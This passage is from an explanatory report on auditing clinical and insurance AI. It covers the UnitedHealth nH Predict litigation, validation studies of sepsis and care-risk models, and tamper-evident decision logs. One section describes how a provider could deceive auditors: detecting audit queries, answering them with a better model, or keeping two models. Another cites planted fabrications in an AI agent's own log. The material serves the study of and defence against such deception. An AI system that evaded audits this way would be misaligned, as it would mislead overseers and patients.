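| Development and use of nH Predict | Documents on how it works, its goals, its expected benefits and whether the designers meant it to supplant physicians' decisions, plus the names of the people who developed it | The "data, rules, source code, and medical guidelines" behind it |
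| Business and finance | Documents on buying naviHealth to handle post-acute claims, and on projected savings | The company's overall value, revenue and profits |
| Investigations | Documents on government investigations of nH Predict or other AI in post-acute claims | Internal investigations involving other algorithms or AI tools |
| Staff incentives | Evaluation, pay and discipline documents for post-acute coordinators and medical directors, since November 2017 | Disciplinary records of other naviHealth staff |
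| AI Review Board | Documents on this internal board's oversight of nH Predict, and its members' names | Nothing |
| People behind the denials | Names and contact details of the staff involved in 300 patients' cases, and the names of everyone who trained staff to use nH Predict | Names of the staff in all other cases, who number in the thousands |

The plaintiffs won something in all seven categories, although Becker's Payer Issues counted six in *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*.

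UnitedHealth wanted to exclude documents from before July 2019, when it started using the program. Elkins refused, because the plaintiffs need earlier documents to see what changed. She cited an October 2024 Senate report, which found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for post-acute care more than doubled after it brought in naviHealth and nH Predict. naviHealth's reviewers and software arrived on the same date, so the increase doesn't show that the software caused the denials. Documents about training and incentives could help separate the software's effect from the reviewers'.

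For auditors, the most important exclusion covers the data, rules, source code and medical guidelines. Elkins excluded them because the plaintiffs had not persuaded her that they were relevant to a contract claim. Her order never mentions trade secrets, and UnitedHealth had not relied on secrecy for this point either. It argued that the code was irrelevant and burdensome to produce, and that other documents already explained the program's inputs and uses. Accounts that present the exclusion as a victory for trade secrecy are therefore wrong. The law firm ArentFox Schiff, in *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*, concluded that courts may order disclosure of such tools' "inner workings". In this case, that is true of the design documents but not of the code.

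The court based the exclusion on relevance, which depends on what the plaintiff alleges, so later cases could be decided differently. Someone who argued that a model was defective, or worked worse for one ethnic group, would have a much stronger argument for seeing its code and data. The court could have dealt with secrecy through a protective order, and it had already issued one in August 2025.

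Elkins's reasoning fits the contract claims fairly well, since nurses can follow an estimate without question however the program calculates it. It is less convincing for the "rules", because a software rule that automatically turned an estimate into a review date, for example, would help show who was making the decision. The plaintiffs may still learn of such rules from the design documents.

### What has happened since

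UnitedHealth originally had 21 days to comply. *Order Granting Defendants' Unopposed Motion for Extension of Time* (Elkins, 2026) extended the deadline to May 6 for the staff names and the documents on government investigations, and to May 20 for the disciplinary records. These deadlines did not make the material public, because parties normally exchange evidence with each other and file only a small part of it with the court.

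The two sides spent the summer arguing about money. The plaintiffs say members overpaid for their insurance because they were paying for human review and did not get it. To calculate the overpayment, they asked for the bids UnitedHealth submits to Medicare, which contain the figures used to set premiums. UnitedHealth objected and also wanted to add a new defense, the *filed-rate doctrine*, under which customers generally cannot sue over a price that a company has filed with a regulator. The plaintiffs complained in the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) that the company would not respond to their requests unless they consented to this defense.

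Elkins allowed the new defense after a hearing on September 1, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026). She also moved the deadline for the plaintiffs' expert evidence to October 14 and asked both sides to propose other changes to the schedule. Under the earlier schedule, set in Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the plaintiffs had until December 31, 2026 to ask for permission to represent the whole class, and the case would be ready for trial around December 6, 2027.

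That would be more than five years after UnitedHealthcare stopped paying for Lokken's care. William Hull and Carol Clemens were themselves plaintiffs when the complaint was amended in April 2024, but both have since died and their representatives have replaced them. Hull's executors replaced him after the *Plaintiffs' Unopposed Motion for Substitution of Parties* (2026) was filed in July.

### How a protective order works

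Discovery would be much harder if everything a company handed over became public. A protective order deals with this by limiting who may see the evidence and what they may do with it. A recent example from health care is the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts' *Stipulated HIPAA-Qualified Protective Order* (2026). It comes from an antitrust case about Zelis, a company that helps insurers set payments for out-of-network care. The procedure works like this:

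1. The side that produces a document labels it. "Confidential" covers patient records and ordinary business secrets. "Highly Confidential – Outside Counsel Only" is for current trade secrets and similar material whose release would cause serious harm.
2. The label determines who may read the document. A company's own lawyers, and employees whose help the case requires, can see the first kind but not the second. Outside lawyers and the experts they hire can see both.
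3. Each expert, or a representative of the expert's firm, signs a promise to obey the order and use the material only for this case. Nobody who currently works for a defendant can serve as the other side's expert without consent or the court's permission.
4. Hospitals and insurers may hand over patient records without asking each patient, because the order meets HIPAA's conditions for lawsuits. Lawyers have to redact or seal the records before filing them. They also cannot approach patients they find in the data for evidence, unless the other side agrees or the judge allows it.
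5. Recipients keep electronic files on access-controlled systems and on password-protected or encrypted devices. They may not put the material into a public chatbot, though they can use AI tools that keep it isolated.
6. A recipient who thinks a label is unjustified can challenge it. The side that applied the label normally has ten days to respond and must justify it. If they cannot agree, the challenger can go to the judge.
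7. Within 60 days after the case ends, recipients return or destroy the material, with exceptions for lawyers' own work and documents filed with the court.

Courts often add stricter rules for source code. These rules developed largely in patent cases, for which the federal court for Northern California publishes a model order. Under that order, the side that wants to examine the code first names its expert to the owner, who can object if the expert works for a competitor. The owner then loads the code onto a computer with no internet connection in a secure room, usually at its lawyers' office. The expert can read and search the code but cannot copy it onto another device, and the owner may watch to enforce this. The expert can ask for printouts of the limited portions needed for a report or court filing. The lawyers keep a record of everyone who has inspected the code. After the expert writes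 a report, the other side can question her about it under oath.

If the court had allowed such a review of nH Predict, an expert could have learned which facts about a patient the program uses and how it combines them. With the parameters and Lokken's data as well, she could have recalculated the program's estimate for him. She would still have needed separate evidence that naviHealth ran the version she reviewed in 2022 and that a physician read his records.

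The confidentiality that makes this kind of access possible also keeps the public from checking the result. For example, the plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth refused to authorize inpatient rehabilitation for one of them, Frank Chester Perry. UnitedHealth replied that it had approved the request, and filed a two-page "Medical Director Review Form" as evidence. In the *Joint Motion to Seal* (2026), it asked the court to keep the form sealed because it contains Perry's health information. That is a good reason, but while the form is sealed, outsiders cannot tell whether UnitedHealth approved or denied the request.

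### Medicare's records on WISeR

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone, including people who have not been denied care themselves, request documents from a federal agency and sue if the agency doesn't release them. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, sued for records about WISeR, Medicare's trial of AI-assisted prior authorization. Medicare pays the vendors in the trial a share of the money it saves when they deny care, so there is good reason to ask how they reach their decisions.

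The EFF's suit led to the release of records in September and October 2026, which showed that the agency had sent compliance demands to four of the six vendors. The trial had started only that January, so the agency found reason to intervene with most of its contractors within months. The demands do not show how many patients wrongly went without care, or whether a model, a clinician or slow paperwork was at fault.

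Records requests also have limits that discovery does not. They cover only documents the agency holds, so they can't reveal a model's parameters if the vendor never gave them to Medicare. Like the FDA, the agency can withhold companies' confidential information, and it can withhold files whose release would invade a patient's privacy. Outsiders therefore lack the patient records they need to check a particular denial. A records request also doesn't allow the EFF to question a vendor's staff under oath or send an expert to inspect the vendor's software.

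### What a company finds when it reviews itself

An insurer faces none of these obstacles when it examines its own decisions, because it already has the patient records, software and staff. But UnitedHealth's own November 2026 review examined how its policies are written, not how its staff apply them.

This kind of review can find a policy that contradicts Medicare's rules or is too vague to follow. It cannot settle the dispute in *Lokken*, where the plaintiffs' main complaint is that the company did not follow its own plan documents, in which it promised that clinical staff and physicians would decide. To test whether it kept that promise, a reviewer would have to compare the estimate, the patient's records and the physician's notes for each denial in a sample.

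### Which of the six claims did these routes reach?

Discovery in *Lokken* has come closest to testing the promised human review. The plaintiffs can now compare the company's account with its training materials and staff incentives, and they know whom to question about 300 patients' cases. No court has yet ruled on what this evidence shows.

The evidence on whether nH Predict performs well and fairly across patients is less direct. The plaintiffs are entitled to the company's documents analyzing the program, which may include accuracy tests, but they cannot repeat those tests without the underlying data. The Medicare appeals process addresses whether the advice was medically sound for a particular patient, but most patients never appeal.

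Three claims remain: that the input was authentic, that the approved model ran, and that its output was computed correctly. They are not in dispute in *Lokken*, and nothing made public in the case tests them. A future plaintiff could demand evidence on all three, but discovery can only produce records that exist. She would need the insurer to have kept the input, the model version and the output from the day of the decision.

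## How much can be learned from results alone?

A hospital that keeps a model's inputs and outputs can test the model without seeing its parameters. An auditor compares the model's predictions with what later happened to the patients. This tests whether the model performs well and fairly across patients. Two such audits found serious faults in a sepsis alarm and a score for allocating extra care, both of which American hospitals used on a huge scale.

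### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs start to fail. Early treatment saves lives, but the first signs are vague. In 2018 Epic, whose record-keeping software serves about half of American patients, released a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published what they described as the model's first independent validation. The model had scored patients at the university's hospital every 15 minutes, and the researchers compared those scores with records of who developed sepsis. The data covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019, and sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays.

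The Michigan team's main measure was the *area under the curve*, or AUROC. This is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and 1 is perfect. The team measured 0.63, while Epic's own documents gave a range of 0.76 to 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

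At the alert threshold the hospital had chosen, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18%). Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, and the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases. It also added little to what doctors had noticed themselves, since they had given timely antibiotics to all but 183 of the patients it caught.

Epic replied that the researchers had picked a low threshold, suited to a rapid-response team that wants to flag many patients, and had skipped the tuning that should come before real use. Epic also said the model would probably have caught those 183 patients, Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. But the threshold was within Epic's recommended range, and the AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold. Epic also denied that the model was secret, saying that hospital administrators could see the full formula. If so, what was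 still needed was a test on real patients, which Michigan could run because it already held both the scores and the records.

The two AUROCs differed largely because the two sides defined sepsis and dated its onset differently. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset to when a clinician intervened. Singh did not think Epic's analysis was wrong, but it measured how well the model predicted sepsis that clinicians had already recognized.

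In a later Michigan study of 77,000 patients, the model's measured accuracy depended heavily on when the predictions were made. Its AUROC was 0.87 for predictions from the whole hospital stay, 0.62 for only those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53 for only those made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. The researchers suspect that the model was responding to tests and treatments that doctors order when they already suspect sepsis, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). An auditor with the same scores and outcomes but no timestamps could have concluded that the model was very good.

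### Does the new version work better?

Epic released a replacement for its sepsis algorithm in 2022. It had begun work in February 2021, four months before the first Michigan study appeared, so the study did not prompt the overhaul but may have influenced it. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* reports that it now uses Sepsis-3, an international definition that combines suspected infection with signs of organ failure. Hospitals can train the new algorithm on their own patients' data.

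In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the updated model on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. It outperformed the original model in all four. The original's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients.

| Health system | AUROC of the new version | Score at which it catches 60% of cases | Flagged patients who developed sepsis |
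|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

Most alerts are still false alarms, and the same score means different things at different sites. If Michigan used Emory's threshold of 37, it would miss many more cases. The results also leave out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a blood count, because the model is unreliable for them. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. The researchers found no major differences in performance by age, sex, race or ethnicity beyond those explained by how common sepsis was in each group. As of August 2025, more than 100 health care organizations were still using the original model.

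The definition of sepsis can change a model's measured performance even on the same records. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the new version on 198,494 visits at Mass General Brigham, a Boston health system. Across three standard definitions, the number of sepsis cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832 and the AUROC from 0.85 to 0.94. The AUROC for Sepsis-3 was 0.89, but it dropped to 0.75 when they used only predictions from before a doctor first ordered a lactate test, a common step when sepsis is suspected.

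The Boston team hid the scores from clinicians, which avoided a problem that the four-system study could not avoid. An alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and researchers later use these orders to help identify sepsis. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated their results, although sepsis rates did not change after the new model arrived. The problem is worse in the anemia case described at the start. If a model suggests a diagnosis, the hospital bills for it, and an auditor then treats the bill as proof of the diagnosis, the audit is partly checking the model against its own output. The auditor would need the blood results, or a doctor who reads the chart without seeing the suggestion.

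Outside studies sometimes confirm vendors' own figures. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled 22 outside studies of Epic's tools. Epic's patient deterioration index had an AUROC of 0.79, close to the 0.80 Epic reported. The original sepsis model and the tools for predicting readmission and death all performed below the ranges Epic reported. Results for every tool varied widely between hospitals, so an audit at one hospital is weak evidence about performance at another, and a convincing test needs audits at many hospitals.

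### Optum's score for extra care

In October 2019, a study in *Science* of patients at a large academic hospital revealed racial bias in Optum's tool for finding patients who need extra care. Its lead author also submitted the study to PrivacyCon, the Federal Trade Commission's privacy conference (Obermeyer, 2020).

The tool used each patient's insurance claims from one year, but not their race, to produce a risk score for the next. Patients above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for a program with dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The hospital asked doctors to consider enrolling patients above the 55th. The researchers obtained the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015 and compared people with the same score.

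Black patients were sicker, averaging 4.8 active chronic conditions at the 97th percentile, compared with 3.8 for White patients. The researchers then simulated a fairer cutoff by replacing healthier White patients just above it with sicker Black patients just below it, until the two groups were equally healthy at the cutoff. In the simulation, the Black share of patients who automatically qualified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

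The tool would have passed an audit based only on patients' bills. Its developer had trained it to predict how much a patient would cost, and Black and White patients with the same score did cost about the same. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients averaged $35,541 and White patients $34,059. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, because they received less care. Accurate predictions of cost therefore underestimated how much care Black patients needed.

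Few outsiders get enough data to find this out. Researchers outside a company can often document a disparity but only guess at its cause, as Obermeyer's team explains in the study's opening pages (reprinted for students in Stoyanovich and Wood's *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*). The team, however, had the inputs, the scores and data on the patients' later health, and knew what the tool was meant to predict, so it did not need the parameters. It had no contact with the manufacturer until it had finished, and no confidentiality agreement limited what it could publish.

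UnitedHealth Group, which owns Optum, defended the product by saying the study had confirmed that the tool was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do", according to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019). It also said that the score was only one factor and that the doctor's knowledge of the patient mattered most, as Fierce Healthcare's *New York Insurance Regulator to Probe Optum Algorithm for Racial Bias* (2019) reports. But the study had already found that doctors corrected only a little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores. New York's regulators told the company to stop using the tool unless it could show that the tool did not discriminate.

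The manufacturer was more cooperative in private. It repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients across the country and found the same problem: at equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total. The manufacturer and the researchers then retrained the model to predict a mixture of health and cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The researchers hoped to build such changes into a future version, but their experiment does not show what hospitals eventually received.

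### Which features does a model rely on?

Outcomes can show that a model fails, but not why. In *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers* (DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, 2023), researchers at the University of Washington and Stanford investigated the reasons for skin cancer models' failures. They studied five classifiers, models that sort images into categories, here melanoma and harmless spots that resemble it.

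1. For each classifier, the researchers trained a second model to edit photographs of skin.
2. The second model changed a photograph just enough to push the classifier's answer from benign to malignant, or the other way.
3. Dermatologists compared the two versions and described what had changed.

Some of the changes made medical sense. For example, darker or more irregular pigment in the spot could move the answer toward melanoma, as it might for a dermatologist. But the classifiers also responded to the texture of the surrounding skin and the color balance of the photograph. Such a classifier could perform well in a clinic and then get worse when the clinic buys a new camera. The study does not measure how often this leads to a wrong diagnosis.

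The audit needed different access from the other two. It could use public skin images instead of confidential patient records, but the researchers needed working copies of all five classifiers, because training the editing model requires feedback from inside the classifier about how each small change to a picture affects the answer. An auditor who can only submit pictures can still try the same idea by hand, such as by tinting a photograph and checking the result, but has to guess in advance what to change.

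### Is query access enough?

*Query access*, also called black-box access, lets an auditor submit cases and see only the outputs. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue that this is not enough. They contrast it with white-box access to the model's parameters and internal calculations, and with "outside-the-box" access to documents, training data and the developer's own tests.

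A model has too many possible inputs to test them all, so auditors have to guess which ones matter and may miss a fault that appears only with a rare combination of age, drug and blood result. Queries also test the whole product at once. If the vendor has added a filter that blocks certain outputs, the auditor cannot tell what the model would do without it. A system can pass a simple statistical test for discrimination while its internal reasoning remains biased. A developer who knows the test cases can also correct the answers to those cases without fixing the underlying fault.

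*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends query access as the minimum for a useful audit because it gives evidence about the actual system, works for any type of model and carries less risk of leaks than handing over parameters. The paper leaves open when an auditor needs more. While lobbying on the EU's AI Act in 2021, Google went further and told legislators that there would always be better ways to verify performance than reading source code. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated. They also point out that an auditor could run white-box tests on the vendor's own system without being able to copy the parameters.

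The sepsis and care-score audits support parts of both positions. Neither depended on the parameters, and both revealed faults that reading a formula probably would not have. But the auditors needed to know what the developer had trained the model to predict, which they would not have learned from queries alone. Real outcomes and good documentation seem more valuable than the parameters for judging whether a model works on a hospital's patients. The case for white-box access is stronger when the auditor is looking for rare failures or wants to know why a model fails, as in the dermatology study.

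### What if the provider cheats?

The results of a black-box audit show how a system behaves in practice only if the provider treats the auditor like any other customer, although *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* calls them "guaranteed to be faithful" to that behavior. Volkswagen's diesel cars detected emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them. A vendor could similarly send queries from the auditor's account to a better model, or detect an audit from the queries themselves, for example when a thousand tidy, invented patient records arrive in one afternoon. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) lists two other tricks: supplying a biased sample of past decisions as evidence of fairness, and inventing fair-looking explanations for unfair decisions.

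One defense against manipulated answers is for the auditor to know something about the correct ones. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) analyzes the worst case, in which the provider receives all the queries at once and recognizes every one as part of the audit. What the auditor knows limits how much unfairness the provider can hide, but only if that knowledge is private, because a provider that knows what the auditor expects can adjust its answers to match.

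For example, suppose an auditor has 1,000 test cases, half from Black patients and half from White patients, and privately knows who needs extra care. The auditor would accept up to 50 errors. The provider's real model makes 30 errors, and recommends extra care for 100 of the White patients but only 50 of the Black patients. To make the groups look equal, the provider could add 50 recommendations for Black patients. If those patients don't need the care, the errors rise to 80 and the auditor gets suspicious. The provider can add only 20 without exceeding 50 errors, which narrows the gap from 10 percentage points to 6.

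The defense weakens when answers falsely attributed to the model are medically correct, because they add no errors. For example, a provider that secretly paid doctors to answer the test cases would make its model look both fair and accurate.

Another defense hides which cases the auditor will check. In *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026), the auditor and provider agree on a large set of candidate cases, and the provider has to answer them all. The auditor then looks up a secret subset of the answers using *private information retrieval*, a cryptographic method for reading entries in a database without revealing which ones. With 100,000 candidates and 1,000 secret test cases, the provider can't improve its answers to just the 1,000.

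This makes cheating harder but does not rule it out. The provider knows all the candidates, so it could behave well on the whole set and badly on everyone else. If the candidates do not resemble real patients, passing the audit may be weak evidence of how the model treats the people it serves. The paper suggests adding queries from outside the set, which would help expose a provider that treats the candidates specially.

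These methods also assume an honest auditor. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* considers several auditors who pool their measurements. One of them secretly works for the provider and submits false numbers to make the model look fair.

An auditor cannot prove from queries alone that the model being tested is the one used for patients, because the provider could keep two. Ruling that out requires binding the provider to one model and checking that each answer came from it. Vendors also have grounds to limit the number of queries, since an auditor with enough answers could build a copy of the model.

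Records of ordinary decisions are harder to rig than answers to a test. Epic's model produced its scores during routine care, before anyone in Michigan had published an audit, and the hospital stored them. To cheat, the vendor would have had to improve the model's scores for real patients, which is what an audit is supposed to achieve. But an insurer that receives such records from a hospital still has to trust that nobody has edited or selectively deleted them.

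## How can a hospital show later what the system saw and did?

A hospital can record each AI decision as it happens, sign the record and link it to the one before. Any later edit then creates a mismatch, as long as someone outside the hospital holds a copy of the latest link. But a record may already have been false or incomplete when the hospital made it.

### What one entry contains

In the anemia case, the hospital could write this entry when the doctor accepts the model's suggestion:

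| Field | Contents | What an auditor learns |
|---|---|---|
| Pointers | Where to find the hemoglobin result and the notes from the birth | Which parts of the record the model used |
| Commitment to the input | A fingerprint of those items, mixed with a random number | Whether anyone has changed them since |
| Model version | Version number and a fingerprint of the parameters | Which model the hospital says it ran |
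| Output | "Suggest anemia from blood loss" | What the doctor was responding to |
| Reviewer | The doctor's identity and decision | Who approved the suggestion |
| Time | When the doctor approved it | Whether this came before the bill |
| Signature | A code made with the hospital's secret key | Who wrote the entry |
| Link | A fingerprint of the previous entry | Where the entry belongs in the sequence |

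The hospital needs both the pointers and the commitment. A pointer may be a search for the patient's latest hemoglobin result, which returns a different value after her next blood test. The commitment fixes the value the model received but hides it, so the hospital also has to keep a copy of the input and the random number used to make the commitment. In a dispute, it gives both to the insurer, which recomputes the commitment and checks that it matches. *Mandato* (2026), a design for logging what AI agents do, uses commitments partly so that the log doesn't have to hold personal data in bulk.

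### Altering the second of three entries

A *hash function* turns any data into a short fingerprint, and in practice different data always give different fingerprints. In a *hash chain*, each entry contains the fingerprint of the entry before it. The example below uses invented four-character fingerprints, but real ones often have 64 characters. It also shows the hemoglobin value itself instead of the commitment a real entry would hold.

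| Entry | Contents | Link to previous entry | Fingerprint of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Another patient, pneumonia suggested | 0000 | 4f1a |
| 2 | Our patient, hemoglobin 11.8, anemia suggested | 4f1a | 9c27 |
| 3 | Another patient, nothing suggested | 9c27 | d3b8 |

A hemoglobin of 11.8 hardly supports the diagnosis. Suppose the insurer questions the bill, and someone at the hospital changes the value to 7.9. The fingerprint of entry 2 becomes 51e0, but entry 3 still contains the old one, 9c27, so anyone who recomputes the chain will find the mismatch. The signature on entry 2 no longer matches the entry either.

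A forger who controls the log and the signing key can also put 51e0 into entry 3, recompute that entry's fingerprint and sign both entries again. A computer could do the same for thousands of later entries within seconds, and the new chain would pass every check. The forger could also delete entry 3, because entries 1 and 2 would still fit together. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) points out that a chain still passes verification after losing its newest entries.

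Giving the latest fingerprint to an outsider guards against this. If the insurer received d3b8 on the day of the birth, the hospital cannot produce an altered chain that ends in d3b8. The outsider can also be a timestamping service, which adds the date and time to the fingerprint and signs the result. The hospital sends only the fingerprint, so the service learns nothing about the patients. *Mandato* notes that in the EU, timestamps from officially qualified providers carry a legal presumption that the data are intact.

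Outside timestamps protect only the entries that existed when the hospital sent the fingerprint. If it sends one each evening, it can rewrite that day's entries until then. The timestamping service's signatures also expire, typically after a few years, so a hospital that keeps records for decades has to renew its timestamps. Some prototypes have no outside witness, including the system of signed AI decision receipts in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026).

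The basic check is reliable and takes little computing time. In *AuditWeave*, Nakrani (2026) tested a hash-chained log with four kinds of alteration in 2,000 randomized trials, and the software detected every alteration. Recording an event took tens of microseconds.

### ClinGuard

*ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026), mainly from Duke University, presents the most detailed clinical design. Its system supervises AI agents as they arrange care, such as a patient's transfer from a hospital to a nursing facility. The agent proposes an action, and a separate program applies fixed rules to approve it, return it for revision, block it or send it to a person.

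For each proposal, ClinGuard stores a detailed decision record and adds a compact "envelope" to the chain. The envelope contains separate fingerprints of the information the system had, the proposal, the result of the check and the action. The system fixes the fingerprint of the information before the agent proposes anything, so the hospital cannot later claim that the system had more information. In one worked example, the agent wants to send a patient's file to a nursing facility without a required screening form. The record shows which rule the proposal broke, which facilities the system rejected and why, and that a case manager still has to sign off.

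The envelope identifies the exact build of the program that checked the proposal, but it has no field for the parameters of the AI model that made the proposal, so it would not show whether the approved model ran. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that insiders could cut off the end of the chain or replace the whole record. They therefore require hospitals to regularly publish the latest fingerprint to an outside witness, keep the ledger on storage that nobody can overwrite, and give their oversight staff a read-only copy.

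The tests used synthetic patients and past hospital records, not live care. Adding an entry took less than 0.04 milliseconds, whether the chain held 100 entries or 100,000, and verifying 100,000 entries took about two-thirds of a second. The tests also included proposals with planted faults, such as a made-up policy number or a false report that a task was complete. ClinGuard caught 91.1% of 1,000 faulty proposals based on synthetic patients and 87.4% of 500 based on hospital records. Nearly all the faults it missed involved documents that were also absent from the unaltered cases.

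These results show that keeping the ledger adds little overhead, but the planted faults tested only the rules. The researchers timed the verification of an intact chain and report no attempt to tamper with one. ClinGuard approved none of the 674 transactions in the main load test. The check for human sign-off never ran, because no proposal required it. A trial at Duke is planned, and three of the five authors have applied for a patent on the methods.

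### Why the length of an entry matters

Encryption hides a log entry's contents but usually not its size. An entry about a scan or a long clinical note tends to be larger than one about a single blood result. From the sizes alone, a storage company could guess that a patient had a scan, or that a visit to a psychiatric clinic produced a long note.

Kao (2026), in *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows*, avoids this by making every entry the same size. Each has a fixed number of fields, and each field holds one fingerprint, for example of the input, the output or the model version. Kao, who works for a company that builds such systems, finds that 8 to 12 fields are usually enough. With 256-bit fingerprints, 12 fields take up 384 bytes, whether the decision involved one hemoglobin value or a full MRI scan. The hospital signs the entry and links it to the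 others with the formula

ℓ*ⱼ* = *H*(ℓ*ⱼ*₋₁ ∥ *evⱼ*)

Here *H* is the hash function, *evⱼ* is the new entry, ℓ*ⱼ*₋₁ is the previous link, and ∥ means joining the two. A prototype produced about 35,000 signed entries a second on one processor core, using made-up data.

Kao proves that, in practice, one entry cannot fit two different events, that nobody can forge an entry without the signing key, and that two different histories cannot end in the same link. These properties do not guarantee that the fingerprints hide the data. The formula for the fields includes no random number, so unless the designer adds one, an outsider could guess the contents of a field that covers only a hemoglobin value. Even when entries are all the same length, they reveal how many decisions the hospital made and when.

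### What if the first reading was false?

If someone forges a scan before it reaches the model, the chain will preserve the forgery. In 2019, researchers showed that an attacker could use AI to add or remove signs of disease in three-dimensional scans. *Cybersecurity considerations for radiology departments involved with artificial intelligence* reported no known real attack of this kind as of 2023.

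The proposed remedy is for the scanner to sign each image at the moment of creation. DICOM, the international standard for medical images, has included digital signatures since 2001. One type, in DICOM (2022), lets anyone check that the pixels have not changed since the device created the image, but devices do not have to provide this signature.

*Cybersecurity in PACS and Medical Imaging*, a 2020 review, found that very few scanners could sign images. Hospitals had little reason to ask for signatures because most of their other equipment could not use them, so manufacturers had little reason to offer them. There was also no widely accepted way to renew the keys and certificates on the machines.

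Progress since then seems slow. DICOM (2026) still permits MD5, an old hash function for which attackers can create two files with the same fingerprint. In March 2026, *Cryptography Update for Digital Signature and Media Storage Security* (Zhang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) presented a first draft of an update with modern algorithms. Mickael Tordjman, who led the study of fake X-rays described earlier, recommends signatures linked to the technologist who takes the image. But he told Radiology Today in 2026 that manufacturers were still asking whether to use a watermark or a cryptographic key.

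A hospital with older scanners can put a small computer between each scanner and the image archive to sign the images as they pass through. This is easier than replacing the scanners, but if someone alters an image before it reaches that computer, the computer will give the altered image a valid signature. An attacker can also remove a signature, which won't look suspicious if the archive is full of unsigned images.

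Balan, Learney and Wood (2025) note in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* that even ordinary processing, such as cropping or resizing a photograph, invalidates the camera's signature. Many medical models take a smaller copy of a scan, so the hospital has to keep the signed original and show how it made the copy. Even a valid signature does not show which patient was scanned.

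Laboratories could sign blood results too, as suggested earlier, though most results still travel between hospital systems unsigned.

### What if nobody logged the decision?

A hash chain cannot reveal that an entry was never written. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) describes an experiment with 28 omissions and fabrications planted in a log kept by an AI agent's own software. The hash chain flagged none of them, while a separate log kept outside that software flagged all 28. *Mandato* states that an auditor can verify a log's "completeness", but this can only mean verifying that nobody has removed existing entries.

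One remedy is to block any action that the system cannot record. ClinGuard works this way, so a fault in the ledger stops the AI tool, and the hospital needs a plan for working without the tool. Blocking also doesn't help record what happens when a doctor consults a chatbot that isn't connected to the log.

Another remedy is a counter that the hospital cannot reset. If the vendor's counter reaches 500 in a month and the hospital's chain has grown by 480 entries, 20 are missing. The insurer can similarly compare the chain with its claims. Suppose the hospital bills for 60 cases of anemia, but the chain shows only 45 accepted suggestions. The other 15 may be diagnoses that doctors made themselves or AI suggestions that nobody logged.

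To tell these apart, the insurer needs to know when AI was involved. HL7, which develops standards for exchanging health records, is working on a label for this. Its guide, *AI Transparency on FHIR*, requires the label on any data that AI has influenced, but does not always require details such as whether a person reviewed the output. The guide was still a draft when it went to a ballot in January 2026. A hospital that hides a decision from its log could also leave off the label. Reconciling AI logs with claims does not yet appear to be an established practice. According to *The Missing Layer* (Kumar and Jha, 2026), every team that deploys AI agents designs its own audit records, so an insurer would also have to deal with many formats.

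Without a trusted counter, an auditor can estimate the number of missing entries by comparing two incomplete logs. Ecologists estimate fish populations similarly, by marking some fish and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. Suppose the model's server logged 80 decisions and the hospital's record system logged 60, with 48 in both. The server logged 48 of the hospital's 60, or 80%. If it also logged 80% of all decisions, there were 100 in total. The two logs together contain 92 different decisions, so about 8 are in neither.

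This assumes that the logs lose entries independently. If one network failure erases the same decisions from both, the estimate will be too low. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) tested the method on AI agents and found that, with two such logs alone, the estimated range contained the true number in only 10 of 277 runs. The method also needed a record of what the agents' actions had changed. An insurer's claims might serve as that record for a hospital, but the study did not test this.

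### What if the reviewer clicked without reading?

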